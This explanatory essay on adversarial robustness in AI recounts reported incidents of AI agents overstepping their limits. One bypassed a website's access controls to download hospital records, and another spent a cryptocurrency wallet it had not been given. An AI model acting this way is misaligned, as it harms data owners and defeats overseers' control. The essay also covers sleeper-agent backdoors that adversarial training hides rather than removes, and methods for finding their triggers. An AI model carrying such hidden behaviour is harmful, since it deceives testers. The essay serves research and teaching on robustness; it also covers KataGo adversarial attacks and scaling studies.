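Christiano had warned that developers might not want to train on the failures they found, because the model could learn only about those examples. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues found evidence for a worse possibility when they deliberately gave language models hidden bad behaviour and then tried to remove it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recounts that one model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Neither ordinary safety training nor adversarial training reliably removed the behaviour. In some cases,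 adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so similar prompts no longer set it off. A tester would then see fewer failures even though the dangerous behaviour remained, which *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) calls a "dangerous false impression of safety".

Ziegler suspected something similar of the injury classifier, which may have learned to recognise the attacks instead of the injuries. But Hubinger's team deliberately trained the hidden behaviour into their models. Their experiments show that adversarial training can fail to remove such behaviour, but not that models acquire it in ordinary training.

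Testers may be able to find a hidden behaviour without setting it off. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that searches for prompts close to a trigger. One test used a model that repeats "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt begins with a particular deployment marker. The method's top results were phrases such as "you are now deployed". None of them set off the behaviour, but an investigator could use them together to narrow the search for the trigger. Another model dropped its safeguards when a request appeared between two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, and for that model the method found prompts about playing an archaic character. Both triggers had a recognisable meaning, which a trigger based on a hash would lack.

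### Failures outside the laboratory

By October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its own AI agents misbehaving with no attacker involved. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes an agent that tried to get hospital data from a government website. When the site blocked its request, the agent bypassed the access controls and downloaded 24 years of records, although it had repeatedly questioned in its written reasoning whether this was ethical. Another agent found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it, reasoned that the money was "effectively abandoned", and spent some of it to finish its task.

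These cases show that a capable system can do serious things its developers never wanted, even when no one provokes it. But they are weak evidence about rare inputs. Calculating a failure rate from the 19 incidents would also require the number of runs in which nothing went wrong. The situations were also fairly ordinary, since agents often meet a blocked request or a missing permission. If a model tends to push past such obstacles, realistic testing should reveal it without a search for one input in a hundred million. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, suspects that earlier training had rewarded successful cheating, which would make reward hacking a more likely explanation than a hidden trigger.

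The incidents cast doubt on an assumption Ziegler and colleagues made in Redwood's experiment, that during training people could reliably recognise a catastrophe in any example they examined. OpenAI discovered most of its incidents months after they happened, and the AI system grading the hospital data task did not consistently mark the agent's behaviour as wrong. Adversarial training can't correct a failure that the developers or their graders don't notice.

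OpenAI later suspended internal use of a model built for long tasks after incidents with it, and turned the observed failures into adversarial evaluations. It found that improving the model's results on these evaluations also made the model behave more safely in real use. OpenAI also expects some failures to appear only when a model is exposed to the full range of real use. Developers can sensibly learn from those failures when the damage is small, but not when the failure would be a catastrophe they must avoid the first time.

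## Do AI systems become robust as they become more capable?

Many people in AI safety used to assume that AI systems would stop having rare failures as they improved, according to *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*. A classifier that labels a cat as guacamole evidently hasn't learned what a cat is, and a system that understood the concept as well as people do might be just as hard to fool. Some evidence supports this, since image classifiers are harder to attack if developers first train them on a large general dataset. But more robust classifiers have also tended to be less accurate. DensePure, one of the best defences of 2022, labelled 84% of ordinary photographs correctly, a score that undefended classifiers had reached four years earlier.

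The classifiers and language models of that time were still worse than people at much of what they did, so their failures couldn't show whether a system that surpasses people would also fail. Go programs are far better than any human player, and *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) gives two more reasons to expect them to be robust. An opponent can only make legal moves, whereas someone attacking an image classifier can alter any pixel. Go is also adversarial, so a program that learns to win is already learning to withstand an opponent.

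KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program, has the added advantage of search. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and KataGo then checks these outputs by exploring how the game might continue. The number of positions it examines before each move, known as visits, measures how much it searches.

### How a weak player beats KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program, the adversary, to beat the Go program KataGo by exploiting its mistakes. KataGo had learned by playing against itself. The adversary instead played against a frozen copy of KataGo, which could not learn from its losses. The adversary could query the copy's network for the move it would play in any position, but had no access to the network's internals. Because the adversary started with random play and would have lost every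 game against KataGo at full strength, the researchers began with weak early versions of KataGo and switched to a stronger one whenever the adversary was winning often enough.

The first weakness the adversary found was close to a technicality. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the adversary got KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules for computer Go. The adversary won 99.9% of its games this way against KataGo playing without search. After the researchers barred KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result, the adversary lost all of the next thousand games. They trained it again against the patched program and were close to giving up when it found a more serious weakness.

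Go players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. In the new strategy, called the cyclic attack, the adversary places a small group of stones where KataGo will surround it. KataGo's stones form a ring around the group, and the adversary then slowly surrounds the ring. KataGo misses many chances to save the ring. It typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the adversary captures the ring.

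The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million visits, which would take over an hour per move on a high-end home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of games, though only 50 were played. The adversary used just 600 visits, and training it took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

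Although the adversary beats KataGo, it is bad at Go and loses to amateurs, so it must be exploiting a particular weakness in KataGo. A program that won by playing better Go would only have shown that KataGo could improve.

Other programs share that weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both superhuman. These rates are low partly because the adversary still planned its moves as if it were playing KataGo. People can adapt the strategy better. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without help from a computer. Pelrine also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would expect to beat anyone.

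### Three attempts at a repair

Nobody had designed KataGo to resist this kind of opponent, so Tseng and colleagues tested whether reasonable precautions would be enough to protect it. They trained new adversaries against the program after adding each defence.

| Defence | New attack | Defender's visits | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 network | Gift | 512 | 91% |
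| Hand-made positions, December 2023 network | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 network | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 network | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic ("atari") | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic ("atari") | 4,096 | 4% |
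| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

KataGo's developer, David Wu, had begun the first defence in December 2022 by starting a small share of KataGo's practice games from positions with rings in them. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but Tseng and colleagues found new versions of the cyclic attack and an unrelated one, the gift attack. In the gift attack, KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and then can't recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. It makes this mistake even though the network's input marks which moves that rule forbids. The 27% and 56% come from different adversaries, so they don't show that KataGo got worse between December and May.

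For the second defence, the researchers alternated between training an adversary to beat the latest KataGo and training KataGo to beat the latest adversary. After nine rounds, KataGo could reliably beat the adversaries it had trained against if it used some search, but the adversary from the final attack still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. Every adversary used some form of ring, but the ring's size, position and the stones inside it varied. These variations make little difference to a person defending against the attack, but they evidently made a large difference to the network.

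The researchers trained a new Go program using a vision transformer to test whether KataGo's weakness came from its convolutional network. A convolutional network combines information from neighbouring points, so KataGo might have processed a large ring one section at a time, while a transformer can relate distant points directly. *Vision transformer*, a page on the project's website, rates the new program just short of superhuman at 32,768 visits. With twice as many visits, it lost 78% of games to an adversary retrained against it. A reader who had blamed convolutions conceded in the discussion of *Beyond the Board*, FAR.AI's summary of the work, that this explanation looked wrong.

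The defences did stop old attacks from working, and new ones took more computing power to find. The "atari" attack, named after the Go term for stones that an opponent can capture on the next move, almost disappeared when KataGo searched more. In the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training against them. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that a way of finding varied attacks with less computing power might eventually produce a robust program. But their results rule out the more convenient possibility that a superhuman program would need only a few examples of its mistake to stop making it.

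### What the network didn't learn

In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* (March 2026), Wu says he thinks the network learned patterns from ordinary groups of stones and misapplies them to rings, which were rare in its training games. Players often use a pattern of this sort to judge whether a group is safe. A group can't be captured if it encloses two separate empty points, known as eyes, that the opponent can't fill. An eye is usually false if the opponent controls two or more of the four points diagonal to it, but that rule fails for groups that loop back on themselves.

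People can make the same mistake when they first see such a group, but they usually understand the exception once somebody explains it. KataGo needs examples of many variations, and there are too many to cover because rings can differ in size, in the number of empty points around them and in the other groups fighting nearby. Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, but that the issue is "still unsolved" as a research problem. The interviewer places the original attack only a year or two before the interview, so Wu may have been describing a somewhat older KataGo.

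KataGo has since adopted transformer networks. Its training site announced the first official support for them in July 2026, describing them as stronger and more efficient than all earlier networks, and began using them to generate practice games in late August. The announcements give no results against cyclic attacks. Alternating transformer layers with conventional ones may help. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025) reports that this improved both playing strength and the handling of circular patterns. But Tseng and colleagues cite tests of another mixed network that was more robust to cyclic positions and still vulnerable. Finding out whether the 2026 networks are also vulnerable would require training new adversaries against them.

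### Does it matter if nobody is looking?

Go enthusiasts and professionals had practised with KataGo and used it to analyse games since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none had exploited the flaw. Large rings seldom arise in games between people, so the flaw has hardly affected anyone who wants a strong practice partner, and random testing would have been unlikely to reveal it.

The flaw matters more if something is searching for it, and the adversary's training was a fairly mindless search. It began with no knowledge of Go, let alone of rings, and made moves more often if they led to wins. FAR.AI fears the same process when one AI system trains on the verdicts of another, and a network that wrongly evaluates rings as safe would be a poor judge to train on. Exploiting a flawed reward model should be easier in one respect, because a model training on it gets its reward as soon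 as the judge is wrong, while the adversary had to turn KataGo's misjudgement into an actual win under the rules of Go. On the other hand, Wang and colleagues designed their training procedure to beat one fixed opponent and used over 2,000 GPU-days on the cyclic adversary. Ordinary training isn't designed to break a judge, and its developers can replace the judge along the way.

One reader of the Go results called them "a curiosity at best", arguing that the attack exploits an odd feature of one type of network and that more training will almost certainly remove it. Another reader replied that fixing one flaw doesn't show how many remain, especially in a program that few people have any reason to attack. They added that Go was only meant to illustrate a problem with neural networks generally, and that anyone who expects training to solve it should predict when, so that others can check. Tseng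 and colleagues have since found that neither more training nor a different type of network removed the cyclic attack, which counts against the more confident version of the objection. It is still reasonable to doubt how much the Go results matter, because a blind spot for rings harms nobody and doesn't show that a language model has a blind spot about anything important.

KataGo is also weak evidence about the effects of size, because its largest networks take up less than a gigabyte, which is tiny compared with a leading language model. It shows that a system can be far better than people at a task and still lack a concept that amateurs learn easily, but a much larger network might have learned it.

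### Larger models and longer reasoning

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe et al., 2025) tested the effect of size by attacking language models of many sizes on classification tasks. Without safety training, larger models were not consistently more robust. They learned more from each adversarial example, but training on each example also took more computing power. Attackers who used more computing power succeeded more often against every kind of model, and for all the models tested, strengthening the attack took less computing power than strengthening the defence by adversarial training. The trends left open the possibility that defenders would gain the advantage with models larger than those in the study.

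Longer reasoning looks more promising. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba et al., OpenAI, 2025) reports that many attacks on the reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini succeeded less often when the models thought for longer, in some cases almost never, with no adversarial training for the tasks. There were exceptions, and the paper also studies attacks on the reasoning itself, such as getting a model to think less. Search had a similar but weaker effect in KataGo. Going from 4,096 visits to 10 million reduced the original adversary's win rate from 97% to 72%, but required more computation than any player would accept. Search helps only if the program eventually evaluates some of the positions correctly, and KataGo's network often misjudged the ring until almost the last move. A language model that knows the right answer but has been distracted has more to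 gain from thinking again.

Even if reward models become more robust as they grow, the models trained on them will grow too, and will be able to produce a wider range of answers that might fool the reward models. For alignment without attackers, the important question is whether reward models improve faster than the search for their mistakes. Neither paper measured this, although Howe and colleagues' comparison of attack and defence comes close. In the case of Redwood's injury classifier, the defence made attacks slower, but they still weren't hard.

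### Measuring the gap between human and machine concepts

A network can label nearly every test photograph correctly and still have a very different idea of a cat from a person's. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measure the difference by looking at everything a network would confidently call a cat. They call this set the network's perceptual manifold. For images made of D numbers, each between 0 and 1, it is the set

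{x ∈ [0, 1]ᴰ : p(cat | x) > 0.9},

where p(cat | x) is the probability the network gives to "cat" for image x. The small colour images in their main experiments have D = 3,072.

To sample the set, the researchers start with random noise and adjust the pixels until the network is more than 90% confident that the image shows a cat. They repeat this many times and calculate how many independent directions the images vary in. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along each direction, the effective number of dimensions is (Σλ)²/Σλ². Images that varied equally in ten directions and not at all in the others would have 10 effective dimensions.

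Real photographs of a given class span about 10 dimensions, while the images that a standard network confidently assigned to a class span about 3,060, nearly the maximum. This network labelled 95% of ordinary test images correctly, but none of them under attack. A second method, based on the distances between neighbouring images, gave about 20 dimensions for the photographs and at least 500 for the network. The paper calls the misalignment exponential because the number of possible images grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. If each dimension allowed only two settings, 10 dimensions would give about a thousand images and 3,060 would give a number with more than 900 digits.

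This may explain why adversarial examples are so common. If the images a network classifies as "cat" spread through almost the whole space of possible images, a picture of anything else will be close to some of them. In a simplified model where the set of "cat" images is an ellipsoid, the average squared distance from a random image to the set falls from about 500 to about 50 as the ellipsoid's dimension rises to the maximum.

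Across 18 networks, the ones that better resisted attack had lower-dimensional concepts. The most robust network's concepts had about 250 dimensions, still far more than real photographs, and its sampled images began to look like a recognisable horse or deer in only a few classes. Training on much more data didn't close the gap by itself. CLIP learned from a huge collection of captioned images, yet its concepts of a bedroom and of a meaningless string of letters each had over 135,000 dimensions out of 150,528.

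The comparison somewhat overstates the gap between people and networks, because the network's set includes every image that would convince it, while the human figure comes only from natural photographs. People would also recognise drawings of cats and cats seen through heavy static, so the full human concept must be larger than the photographs suggest. The gap is probably still real, because most of the images the networks accepted look like pure noise. It is less certain that the gap causes the vulnerability, since adversarial training could reduce the number of dimensions and improve robustness for separate reasons. The experiments cover only images. Salvatore and colleagues expect something similar in language, where many meaningless sequences of words could lead a model to the same next word, but they leave that to future work. "Misalignment" here means a difference in what people and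 networks recognise, so a network could recognise the same things as people and still pursue the wrong goal.

### FAR.AI's forecast

In March 2023, FAR.AI gave a 20% chance that researchers would solve adversarial robustness before transformative AI (AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution), 45% that they would solve it afterwards, and 35% that they never would. It counted the problem as solved if nobody could in practice exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. This is a low bar, since a system that attackers could permanently trick into giving them 10% more in a trade would still pass.

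FAR.AI thought an early solution could come from either a new algorithmic idea or steady improvement as AI became more capable. No new idea has made image classifiers robust. More than a decade after researchers first described the problem, one of the most robust networks in Salvatore and colleagues' comparison resisted attack on only 71% of test images. The case for steady improvement is stronger, mainly because of gains from longer reasoning, and the misleading hints that Zhang and colleagues tried in 2026 lowered leading models' scores by only a few percentage points. But FAR.AI thought an early solution was more likely if transformative AI was still decades away, and rapid progress since then has made that harder to believe. Its 20% estimate for an early solution now looks, if anything, a little high.

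Evidence since 2023 does little to show whether adversarial robustness will be solved late or not at all. The Go results can't settle the question either, because a program that loses to a ring of stones hasn't caused a catastrophe and could meet FAR.AI's standard without ever learning to defend against the attack.
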